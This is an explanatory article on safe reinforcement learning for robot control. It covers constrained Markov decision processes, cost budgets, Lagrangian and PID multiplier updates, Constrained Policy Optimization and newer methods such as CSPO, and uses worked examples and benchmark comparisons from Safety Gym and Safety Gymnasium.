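# Safe reinforcement learning that trains for the task and for safety together, and its limits for imitation learning

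## Learning a task while avoiding failures: the problem and its terms

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, often the controller of a robot, learns to do a task while keeping failures rare. A failure is any event that the designers want to avoid, such as a collision, a fall or a dropped object. For example, a robot arm might have to push a box across a table to a marked spot without knocking over two wine glasses. These two goals conflict if the glasses stand close to the straight line between the box and the spot, because that line is the quickest route.

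Researchers have studied similar cases. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated arm to pull a red block out from among other blocks without toppling them, and the arm learned to nudge the block clear before grasping it. Safety Gym, a set of simulated test environments from OpenAI, includes tasks in which a small mobile robot pushes a box to a goal while avoiding danger zones and pillars.

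### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process, which divides time into steps. At each step the world is in some state $s$, which here consists of the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the box and the glasses. The agent chooses an action $a$, such as a small movement of the gripper, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

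A policy $\pi$ is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. It is usually a neural network, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. After each action the agent receives a reward $r(s,a)$, a number the designers define. They might give the arm 1 when the box reaches the spot and 0 otherwise, or add a small bonus for every centimetre of progress.

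The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode (one attempt at the task), with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 0.37, and one that arrives after 200 steps for about 0.13. Discounting therefore favours faster routes, which for the arm means the short way past the glasses. Both the world and the policy's choices are partly random, so the agent maximises the expected return, the average over many episodes.

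At the start, a reinforcement learning agent knows neither the transition probabilities nor which actions earn reward. It acts, observes what follows, and makes the actions that led to higher returns more probable. An untrained robot arm moves roughly at random and will eventually sweep a glass off the table, because it has not yet learned to treat a glass differently from empty space. The agent must also keep trying unfamiliar actions, or it would never find better ones. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei call such dangerous attempts a natural consequence of learning by trial and error.

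Practice alone does not solve the problem either. If the reward depends only on the box, a fully trained arm will still knock over a glass whenever that shortens the push.

Failures do no physical damage in a simulator, but on a real robot they can stop learning altogether. Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that tips over a carton of milk while learning to take it out of a fridge. The robot then gathers no experience until somebody wipes up the milk and replaces the carton.

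### Reward, cost and budget

The designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for every broken glass. Ray and colleagues object that the designer must fix the size of the penalty before training, with no way to work out which size will give the desired level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing at all if it is too large, because the arm can avoid breaking glasses by staying in its resting position.

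Their proposal is to keep the two concerns apart. The reward describes the task. A second signal, the safety cost $c(s,a)$, records failures or dangerous behaviour; in Safety Gym it is by default 1 on a step where something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. The designer then sets a cost budget $d$, an upper limit on the expected total cost. This gives the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP:

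$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] \le d$$

Here $G$ is the return defined above, $C = c(s_0, a_0) + \gamma \, c(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 c(s_2, a_2) + \dots$ is the discounted sum of safety costs, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over episodes in which the agent follows $\pi$. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward among all policies whose expected discounted cost is at most $d$. A task can have several costs, each with its own budget.

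The meaning of $d$ depends on how the designer counts costs. Suppose an episode ends as soon as a glass breaks and costs are not discounted. The expected cost is then the probability that an attempt ends in breakage, and $d = 0.01$ permits one such attempt in a hundred. If the episode continues after an unsafe step, costs add up and the budget limits their average total. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which presents an algorithm for much stricter limits, cites a budget of 25 on the benchmark Safety Gymnasium as an example of common practice. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step, that would allow 25 unsafe steps per episode on average. In both cases, the designer sets a limit that has a meaning outside the algorithm, and training determines how heavily to weigh cost against reward, most often with a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on cost.

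Ray and colleagues also conjecture that costs carry over from one task to another better than rewards do. A cost for striking a person applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling the next. They consider the objection that a constraint may only move the problem of specifying what people want, because somebody still has to define the cost, and a badly defined cost can leave the agent unsafe. If the cost in the glass example counts only breakage, an arm that spills the wine stays within budget. They reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs as well. That is a fair reply about method, but the budget still limits only the failures that the cost counts.

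The CMDP is older than its use in robotics. The usual reference is Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which deals with a single controller that has several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost while keeping the others under fixed bounds. The contents list from Routledge, the book's current publisher, includes a chapter on controlling flow and service in a single-server queue; robots were not the model case. Gu, Yang and colleagues trace work on such problems back to 1983 in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

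A CMDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that stays the same over time but may have to choose actions at random, a result that *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) credits to Altman. For example, suppose the short way past the glasses earns a reward of 10 and breaks a glass 30% of the time, a detour earns 4 and breaks nothing, and the budget is 0.1. An arm that always goes the same way must take the detour and earns 4. An arm that takes the short way one time in three has an expected cost of 0.1 and earns 6 on average. It also breaks a glass in one attempt out of ten, which the constraint permits because it limits only the average cost.

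Linear programming solves a CMDP exactly when there are few states and the transition probabilities are known. A robot with cameras has too many possible states, and its transition probabilities are unknown, so researchers approximate the solution with neural networks trained on experience. *SGPC* (2026) proposes a new training algorithm but still starts from the CMDP with $d$ as the cost limit.

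### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

The formula above constrains a single policy, but a training run goes through many policies before the final one. Keeping failures rare during training is therefore a different goal from ending with a safe policy, and an algorithm can meet only one of them. For example, the arm might break 500 glasses before learning a policy that breaks none. A more cautious learner might break only five but finish with a policy that still knocks over a glass in one of every twenty attempts.

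Sources define safe reinforcement learning differently. Kushwaha and colleagues define it as satisfying constraints during both training and deployment. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) treats constrained reinforcement learning as one subfield and uses "safe" for a broader one concerned with safety during the learning process. OpenAI's 2019 announcement of its *Safety Gym* test suite illustrates safety during learning with a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience any.

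Ray and colleagues measure the two goals separately. For the final policy, they report the average return and the average cost per episode. For the training run, they report the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the total number of steps. For example, 2,000 unsafe steps in a million give a rate of 0.002. They concede that a disastrous start can have little effect on the rate if the run is very long, and that a run that alternates between safe and unsafe phases can have the same rate as a steady one.

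*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) makes the same distinction between algorithms. Some aim for the required level of safety once training has converged, and these usually limit total cost, as in the formula above. Others try to guarantee safety during training as well, and these typically impose a limit at every step.

Which goal matters more depends largely on where the agent learns. *SB-TRPO* addresses only the final deployed policy, because it assumes that training takes place in a simulator or another setting where violations do no harm. *ProSh* (2025) also aims for safety during training, and criticises methods that use Lagrange multipliers because they give no formal guarantee of safety, either during training or for the finished policy. Its own guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate of future cost.

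An agent can also fail harmlessly in a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what will follow from an action, as long as the predictions are right. In 2019, Ray and colleagues expected more training to move onto real machines because people and other complex surroundings are hard to simulate. They gave this shift as the main reason to care about failures during learning.

An agent can also avoid failures during training entirely by learning from a fixed set of recorded data. Wachi and colleagues point out that such training carries no risk in itself, because the agent never interacts with the real environment while it learns. This does not guarantee that the finished policy will behave safely.

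### Learning from demonstrations

Imitation learning uses recorded data of a particular kind. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a person steers the arm through the pushing task some hundreds of times, and a computer stores what the cameras showed at each moment together with the command that the person gave. The result is a dataset $D$ of pairs of observation and action, which need contain neither rewards nor costs. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded actions likely:

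$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

The loss is high wherever the policy gives a low probability to what the person did. For policies that output a single movement, designers often use the squared distance between that movement and the person's. Both losses measure disagreement with the demonstrator one action at a time, and neither depends on whether the box arrived or what happened to the glasses. Under the squared distance, a one-centimetre error adds the same amount to the loss in open space as it does right beside a glass.

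Vision-language-action (VLA) models are large policies that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. They are usually trained first by behaviour cloning, for practical reasons. Reinforcement learning would need a reward for each of the thousands of instructions a policy should follow, whereas a demonstration requires only someone who can do the task. An untrained network sending random commands to an arm would almost never finish a long task, so it would almost never receive a reward to learn from. Laboratories can also pool their recordings and train a network that already handles images and language, which then mainly has to learn how to connect them to movement.

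A policy can learn to finish tasks this way and still finish many of them unsafely. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a safety benchmark, reports that the best of its reported models, OpenVLA-OFT, had a success rate of 48%, but one in eight of those successes was unsafe. Its safe success rate, the share of episodes completed without a counted failure, was therefore 42%. For three other models, 25% to 37.5% of successes were unsafe.

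The stronger models in that comparison also tended to be safer, but four models are weak evidence that better imitation will eventually make models safe. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), which adds safety measurements to existing robot benchmarks, found that ranking models by success gave a different order from ranking them by safety.

### Two meanings of "pretraining"

"Pretraining" means different things in work on reinforcement learning and in work on VLA models. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for a first phase of reinforcement learning from scratch, in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator or a robot that moves slowly. The agent is meant to run into unsafe states there so that it can learn to predict them. It then trains on a target task, and the safety constraint should hold throughout that training. For a VLA model, pretraining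 on robot data normally means behaviour cloning on demonstrations.

RL pretraining produces a policy trained to maximize reward, along with recorded experience that includes failures, whereas imitation pretraining produces a policy trained to copy people's actions, using data that typically shows tasks going well. "Fine-tuning" means any further training of the policy after either kind of pretraining.

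### Three approaches

In joint optimisation, designers train one policy on task reward and safety cost at the same time, usually from scratch. The arm's own policy learns to take the box round the glasses.

Other designers keep safety in a separate component, such as a recovery policy that takes over near danger or a safety filter that checks each proposed action and changes it if necessary. The task policy may keep proposing the short path past the glasses, but the safety component stops the arm from taking it.

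The remaining approach pretrains the policy by imitation, then adds constraints by fine-tuning it with reinforcement learning under a cost budget. The arm can already push the box when safety costs first apply.

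## Training one policy on reward and safety cost together

The strongest argument for joint optimisation is that the policy can learn a different way of doing the task. In the glass example, the arm pushes the box towards the glasses or away from them depending on which side it approaches from, and it chooses that side several seconds before any glass is in danger. Reinforcement learning adjusts early decisions according to their later consequences, so an arm penalised for each broken glass can learn to approach from the other side, perhaps with little loss of time. A component that intervenes only near a glass can stop the push, but by then the gripper is already on the wrong side of the box.

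The budget also puts the trade-off in terms people can discuss. A factory manager can argue about a limit of one crash in twenty runs, but hardly anybody could argue sensibly about a penalty weight of 44.4.

These advantages matter only if training finds a good policy within the safety budget. A common complaint, shared by the methods' developers, is that training swings between policies that are too risky and policies that are too cautious.

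### A fixed price on failure

The simplest joint method subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward:

$$r_\lambda(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda \, c(s,a)$$

Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximise $r_\lambda$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of cost. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) showed that the range of workable weights can be narrow. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for leaving a safe region smaller than that circle. With a weight of 1 the robot ran up massive costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

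Searching for the right weight takes a lot of computation. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight simulated tasks, with ten training runs per weight. The 2,000 runs took roughly 23 processor-core hours each.

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its goal by two routes. The fast route gives a reward of 10 and ends in a crash with probability 0.10. The slow route gives a reward of 6 and ends in a crash with probability 0.01. The robot's overall crash probability may be at most 0.05. If the robot takes the fast route with probability $p$, its average reward is $6 + 4p$ and its crash probability is $0.01 + 0.09p$. Reward rises with $p$, so the best policy uses the largest $p$ within the limit, which is 4/9, and its average reward is about 7.78.

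No fixed penalty per crash singles out the best policy. With a penalty of $\lambda$, the fast route scores $10 - 0.10\lambda$ and the slow one $6 - 0.01\lambda$, so the two tie at $\lambda = 4/0.09 \approx 44.4$. Below that value the robot should always take the fast route, which crashes at twice the permitted rate, and above it the robot should always take the slow route, for a reward of only 6. At exactly the tie, every mixture of the two scores 5.56, including always going fast, so nothing steers training toward taking the fast route 4/9 of the time.

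The Lagrange multiplier also does not determine the budget, because it is 44.4 for every budget between 0.01 and 0.10. It measures how much reward the robot gains from a looser limit. Raising the budget by 0.01 lets the robot take the fast route in another ninth of its runs, which raises its average reward by 0.444, or 44.4 per unit of budget.

### The Lagrange multiplier

Lagrangian methods let training adjust the price. They start from the Lagrangian, which combines the reward with the amount by which the policy exceeds its budget:

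$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] - d), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The policy maximises this quantity while the multiplier $\lambda$ minimises it. In each round, the algorithm first improves the policy at the current price, exactly as with a fixed penalty. It then measures the policy's average cost and moves the price:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[C] - d)\big)$$

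The penalty weight on the safety cost rises after a round over budget and falls after a round under it. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the weight changes.

Take the delivery robot with $\lambda = 0$ at the start and $\eta = 200$, and let each round train the robot until it has found the best policy for the current price. A round on the fast route exceeds the budget by 0.05 and adds 10 to the price. A round on the slow route stays 0.04 under the budget and takes 8 off. The robot goes fast for the first five rounds, all of them over budget, while the price climbs from 0 to 50. After that the price runs through a cycle of nine values and returns to 50:

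| Price $\lambda$ | 50 | 42 | 52 | 44 | 54 | 46 | 38 | 48 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | slow | fast | slow | fast | slow | slow | fast | slow | fast |

The robot takes the fast route in four out of every nine rounds. Over this cycle, its average reward is 7.78 and its crash probability is 0.05, exactly matching the best mixture of routes. But each round produces a policy that takes only one route, so stopping training after any round leaves a robot that either crashes twice as often as allowed or is slower than it needs to be. A smaller step size keeps the crash penalty closer to 44.4, but the robot still switches between routes because a single route is best at every other penalty.

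Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) proved in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this pattern is general. If some policy meets the constraints with room to spare, rewards are bounded and the measured averages are unbiased, then the sequence of policies satisfies the constraints in the long run, and its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The theorem does not guarantee either result for any individual policy in the sequence.

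Their example is an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third. No fixed weighting of the three rewards produces this behaviour, although choosing at random between the two available moves at each step does. They propose to make $\lambda$ an input to the policy, train the policy for many values of $\lambda$, and keep updating $\lambda$ after deployment. The delivery robot would then keep a running count of its crashes and change routes accordingly. This solves the mathematical problem, but the deployed robot needs a reliable measure of its own crash rate, which is hard to get when crashes are rare.

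### When a right price exists

In the two-route example, the Lagrange multiplier of 44.4 at least leads to the right average. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) examines whether every constrained problem has such a multiplier.

For a given $\lambda$, let $D(\lambda)$ be the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. It is at least the best reward available within the budget, because the second term is never negative for a policy that keeps to the budget. The smallest $D(\lambda)$ over all $\lambda \ge 0$ is therefore an upper bound on the best permitted reward, and the duality gap is the difference between this bound and that reward. At $\lambda = 44.4$ the fast route gives $10 - 44.4 \times 0.05 = 7.78$ and the slow route gives $6 + 44.4 \times 0.04 = 7.78$. The best mixture of the two routes also earns 7.78, so the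 gap is zero. If the robot always had to take the same route, the best permitted reward would be 6 and the gap would be 1.78.

Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero for any constrained reinforcement learning problem that meets two conditions. All rewards and costs must be bounded, and at least one policy must satisfy every constraint with some margin (Slater's condition). The slow route satisfies Slater's condition here because its cost is 0.01 and the budget is 0.05. No policy can satisfy it when the budget is zero, because cost cannot be negative, so the theorem does not cover the strictest limit a designer might want.

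The result is surprising because the reward is a non-convex function of the policy. The proof avoids this problem by describing a policy through how often it visits each combination of state and action, with later visits counting for less. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. For any weighted average of two policies' frequencies, some policy produces exactly those frequencies. Any point on the straight line between two achievable pairs of cost and reward is therefore achievable too, as with the two routes, and this is enough to prove that there is no gap.

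The theorem allows any policy. For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues derive a weaker version. If the network can imitate every policy to within an error $\epsilon$, the loss is at most a constant times $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\epsilon$ times that constant when $\gamma = 0.99$. They concede that commonly used networks do not meet this requirement, because they usually output only the mean of a distribution over actions and sometimes its variance. For example, a robot that passes a pillar on the left or the right at random needs a distribution with two peaks, but a bell curve has only one and would give some probability to actions that hit the pillar.

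The convergence result for alternating updates also assumes that the learning algorithm comes within a fixed distance of the best policy for every weight on the safety cost. A small grid-world experiment tested what happens when it does. The agent had to reach a goal by crossing one of two bridges, while avoiding the shorter, unsafe one with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when an exact search found the best policy for each weight, and shrank more slowly when the algorithm took a single learning step instead. With a very coarse representation of the policy, the agent could not learn the task at all.

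Uncertainty about the environment can also make the duality gap positive. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the designer knows a transition probability only to within a range and plans for the worst value in it. The gap is positive in this example but zero if the range shrinks to a single value. This matters for a robot that trains in a simulator whose physics is slightly wrong.

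The theory thus gives good grounds for using an adjustable price, but it leaves the harder half of the work to the learning algorithm.

### PPO-Lagrangian

The most common practical version is PPO-Lagrangian. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each policy update small. One round of training works as follows.

1. The current policy acts for a fixed number of steps, often 20,000, and the algorithm records states, actions, rewards and costs.
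2. Two value networks estimate what usually follows from each state, one for reward and one for cost. Comparing these estimates with what actually happened gives each action a reward advantage $A^R$ and a cost advantage $A^C$, which measure how much more reward or cost the action brought than the policy's average.
3. The algorithm combines them into $A = A^R - \lambda A^C$ and makes actions with a positive $A$ more likely.
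4. It updates $\lambda$ from the average cost per episode.

PPO limits step 3 with a clipped objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho, 0.8, 1.2)\,A\big)\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Once an action with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, a further increase does not raise the objective in that round.

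The size of $\lambda$ means little by itself, since a task's rewards may be in the thousands and its costs in the tens. Spoor and colleagues therefore scale the two gradients (the directions in which to change the parameters for more reward and for less cost) to the same length and give the cost gradient a share of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the total weight. Reward and safety then have equal weight at $\lambda = 1$, and safety has nine tenths of the weight at $\lambda = 9$.

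### Damping the multiplier

In real training the policy changes gradually, so the delivery robot would not jump from one route to the other. It would still swing. Suppose that $p$, the probability of the fast route, changes at a speed proportional to that route's lead at the current price, $\dot p = \kappa(4 - 0.09\lambda)$. Suppose also that the price changes in proportion to the excess cost, $\dot\lambda = K_I \cdot 0.09\,(p - \tfrac49)$. Differentiating the first equation and inserting the second gives

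$$\ddot p = -0.0081\,\kappa K_I \left(p - \tfrac49\right)$$

This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring, so $p$ oscillates around 4/9 forever as long as it stays between 0 and 1. Delay causes the oscillation. The multiplier is a running total of past excesses over the budget, so it peaks just as the policy comes back within budget, and then pushes the policy much further than necessary.

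Engineers know this behaviour from thermostats and cruise controls. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the usual multiplier update is what control engineers call integral control, and they add the two other terms of a standard PID controller. With $x_k$ for the excess cost in round $k$, the price becomes

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; K_P\, x_k + K_I\, I_k + K_D\, \Delta_k\big)$$

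The integral term $I_k$ is the running total of past excesses. The proportional term responds to the present excess and disappears when the excess does. The derivative term $\Delta_k$ responds to a rise in cost since the last round, so the penalty weight can start to increase before the cost reaches the limit.

In the spring equation, a proportional term adds $-0.0081\,\kappa K_P\,\dot p$ to the right-hand side. This term opposes the movement of $p$ like friction, so the swings die out and $p$ settles at 4/9. Stooke and colleagues report that their method set a new best result on Safety Gym and was less sensitive to its settings. The damping works only if the policy changes gradually. If each round trained the delivery robot all the way to the best policy for the current penalty weight, the robot would still switch between pure routes.

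### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) removes the delay by computing a new weight for the safety cost at every update. Achiam and colleagues presented it in 2017 as the first general method for constrained reinforcement learning that is guaranteed to nearly satisfy its constraints at every step of training.

CPO restricts its search to a trust region, the set of policies similar enough to the current policy $\pi_k$ that data from $\pi_k$ can still be used to predict their performance. A policy is in this region if its average KL divergence from $\pi_k$, a measure of how differently the two policies distribute their actions, is at most $\delta$. CPO picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those in the region whose predicted cost is within the budget.

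An exact search is too expensive for a network with thousands of parameters, so CPO replaces the curved functions with simple approximations. Let $g$ be the gradient of the reward, $b$ the gradient of the cost, $x_k = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[C] - d$ the current excess, and $H$ a matrix that describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction. The update then solves

$$\max_\theta\; g^\top(\theta - \theta_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_k + b^\top(\theta - \theta_k) \le 0, \quad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^\top H(\theta-\theta_k) \le \delta$$

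The first constraint is the linearised budget, which approximates cost as a linear function of the parameters. With a single cost, the problem can be solved with a formula that includes a multiplier for the cost. CPO recomputes this multiplier from scratch at each update. Because the approximations can be wrong, CPO then checks the proposed step against the recorded data and shortens it until the estimated constraints hold.

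Sometimes a bad step leaves the policy so far over budget that no point in the trust region satisfies the linearised constraint. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a recovery step that only lowers the cost:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b$$

For updates that solve the trust-region problem exactly, before these simplifications, Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the violation:

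$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{k+1}}[C] \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, when the new policy rather than the old one chooses a single action. The bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the fraction is about $1400\,\epsilon_C$, so even an $\epsilon_C$ of 0.01 would permit an excess of 14, more than half of a budget of 25. The practical algorithm also does not quite satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Achiam and colleagues therefore built in a safety margin by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

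The experiments with CPO were more encouraging than the bound. A point robot, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid ran in circles as described above, and the first two also collected green apples while avoiding red bombs. CPO held the cost close to the limit. A Lagrangian method with the same kind of trust region usually met the limit by the end of training but exceeded it along the way. In the four-legged robot's circle task, the Lagrangian method kept the cost about right until the robot learned to run, at around iteration 350. The multiplier needed to meet the limit then rose faster than the method could adjust it. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the point robot's tasks but could reduce the reward substantially.

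### Other repairs

Lyapunov methods replace the single limit on total cost with a limit at every state. They use a function $L(s) \ge 0$ that serves as an allowance for future cost, with $L(s_0) \le d$ at the start. The policy may choose only actions that satisfy

$$c(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[L(s')] \le L(s)$$

At each step, the cost plus the expected next allowance must therefore stay within the current allowance. Applying this inequality at each later state shows that the expected total cost is at most $L(s_0)$, which is within the budget. Chow, Nachum and colleagues developed such methods for continuous actions and applied them to robot navigation, among other tasks. The methods work with standard algorithms such as PPO and are meant to keep policies "near-safe" both during training and at the end.

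Penalised PPO, or P3O, returns to a fixed penalty coefficient but applies it only to expected cost above the budget, $\kappa \max(0, \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] - d)$. In the two-route example, the penalty is zero up to $p = 4/9$, so using the fast route more always improves the objective. Beyond that point, each unit of $p$ adds 4 to the reward and $0.09\kappa$ to the penalty, so the objective falls for any $\kappa$ above 44.4. Any such $\kappa$ makes $p = 4/9$ the best mixture, and the designer needs only a lower bound on $\kappa$. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) object in *CSPO* that large penalties also amplify the errors in estimated gradients.

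An augmented Lagrangian keeps the multiplier and adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. With a penalty strength of $\rho$, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] - \frac{1}{2\rho}\Big(\max(0, \lambda + \rho x)^2 - \lambda^2\Big), \qquad x = \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] - d$$

and the new price is $\max(0, \lambda + \rho x)$. Take $\lambda = 0$ and $\rho = 1000$ for the delivery robot. Its best response in the first round is to take the fast route with probability 0.94, and its excess of 0.0444 moves the price straight to 44.4. In the second round the best response is exactly 4/9, and nothing changes after that. Under the plain multiplier the same robot switched routes for ever.

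That result depends on exact measurements and on training each round to the optimum. Belouadah and colleagues argue that in deep reinforcement learning the shared strength $\rho$ can make the Lagrange multiplier grow too fast and bring the oscillation back, so designers have to tune $\rho$ for each task.

Their own method, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), adds a correction that depends on how sharply the cost responds to the policy's parameters. Under CSPO, the effective price of a policy with excess $x$ is

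$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0, x)}{\lVert \nabla x \rVert^2}$$

where $\nabla x$ is the gradient of the excess and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the excess each correction should remove. Suppose the excess is 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.3. If the gradient has length 1, cost responds weakly to the parameters and the price rises by 3. If the gradient has length 5, a small step already changes the cost a great deal, and the price rises by only 0.12. The correction vanishes within the budget, so it leaves the solutions of the original problem unchanged.

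### What the benchmarks found

The first broad comparison reversed the ranking from 2017. On Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues ran PPO and the related algorithm TRPO without constraints, Lagrangian versions of both, and CPO. According to the trade publication Packt Hub, the suite had 18 environments for safe exploration and 9 more for checking task performance separately from safety. OpenAI described the Lagrangian methods as "surprisingly better than CPO". It also called the results preliminary and said the hardest environments might be too difficult for the techniques of the time. Joshua Achiam led the work on CPO and co-wrote the Safety Gym study, so bias against CPO is an unlikely explanation for the result.

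Newer results make that ranking less clear. Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, with a cost limit of 25, ten million training steps and five runs per method. CPO ended over the limit on at least four tasks, including CarButton, where a simulated car has to press buttons and CPO's cost was 33.3. PPO-Lagrangian also ended over the limit on four tasks, mostly by less. On Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit, CPO earned a reward of 1,639 at a cost of 28.1, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 607 at a cost of 22.6.

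Spoor and colleagues first mapped the trade-off with fixed weights, then compared three ways of setting the multiplier $\lambda$: the best fixed value from their search, the plain update, and a PID update. They trained each method ten times at each of two cost limits on all eight tasks, for 35 million steps per run. The table gives average return and, in brackets, average cost for three of the tasks.

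| Task and cost limit | Best fixed weight | Plain update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal, 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) |
| PointGoal, 25 | 23.8 (25.5) | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) |
| PointCircle, 10 | 43.4 (3.9) | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) |
| PointCircle, 25 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) |
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292 (6.3) | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,444 (26.6) |
| Hopper, 400 | 1,980 (429) | 1,683 (358) | 1,713 (347) |

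No method was best in every case, and the best one often changed with the limit on the same task. Across the sixteen combinations of task and limit, the plain update kept the average safety cost within the limit twelve times, and the PID update and the best fixed weight did so nine times each. Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID setting and left out the derivative term, so their results do not refute Stooke and colleagues. But they do show that a designer cannot assume that switching to PID control will by itself stop the oscillation.

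The choice of settings may matter more than the choice of method. On PointGoal with a cost limit of 25, Spoor and colleagues found that the PID method reached a reward of 24.7 at a cost of 31. Belouadah and colleagues, who used smaller networks and shorter training, found that it reached a reward of 6.4 at a cost of 25 on a task with the same name and limit. PPO-Lagrangian reached a reward of about 22 in both studies.

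Testing at a single cost limit is also a poor way to judge methods. On PointCircle, where a small robot earns reward for circling, return falls steeply once the limit drops below about 20 but hardly changes above that. A method that does well at a limit of 25 was therefore tested on an easy version of the problem. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every task at a strict and a loose limit, for example 20 and 150 for PointCircle.

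CSPO had the highest return among methods that stayed within the limit on most of the nine tasks, including all four navigation tasks. Its lead was often small, as on PointGoal, where its return was 23.8, against 23.1 for APPO, a version of PPO with an augmented Lagrangian. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, its return was 2,008, while three other methods exceeded 2,700 within the limit. Belouadah and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion, so the method still requires some knowledge of the task, but it was less sensitive than PPO-Lagrangian to the multiplier's starting value and step size. All these policies started untrained, so the results may not carry over to policies that have already learned from demonstrations.

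### How much oscillation remains

Belouadah and colleagues measured oscillation by counting violations during training and recording how many epochs (rounds of 20,000 steps) a method needed to get back within the limit after each one. The table gives the average recovery time in epochs, followed by the number of violations.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID | APPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 7.1; 112 | 6.5; 144 | 4.1; 116 | 3.1; 66 |
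| PointButton | 5.1; 83 | 5.0; 125 | 5.2; 145 | 3.7; 104 |
| Ant | 14.0; 122 | 8.9; 135 | 4.6; 139 | 5.2; 123 |
| HalfCheetah | 26.3; 110 | 9.3; 118 | 3.2; 84 | 8.2; 40 |

CSPO and PID control both shorten the long overshoots of the plain Lagrange multiplier. CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on all nine tasks, and PID control did so on seven. The plain multiplier's overshoots are therefore not enough reason to dismiss joint optimisation.

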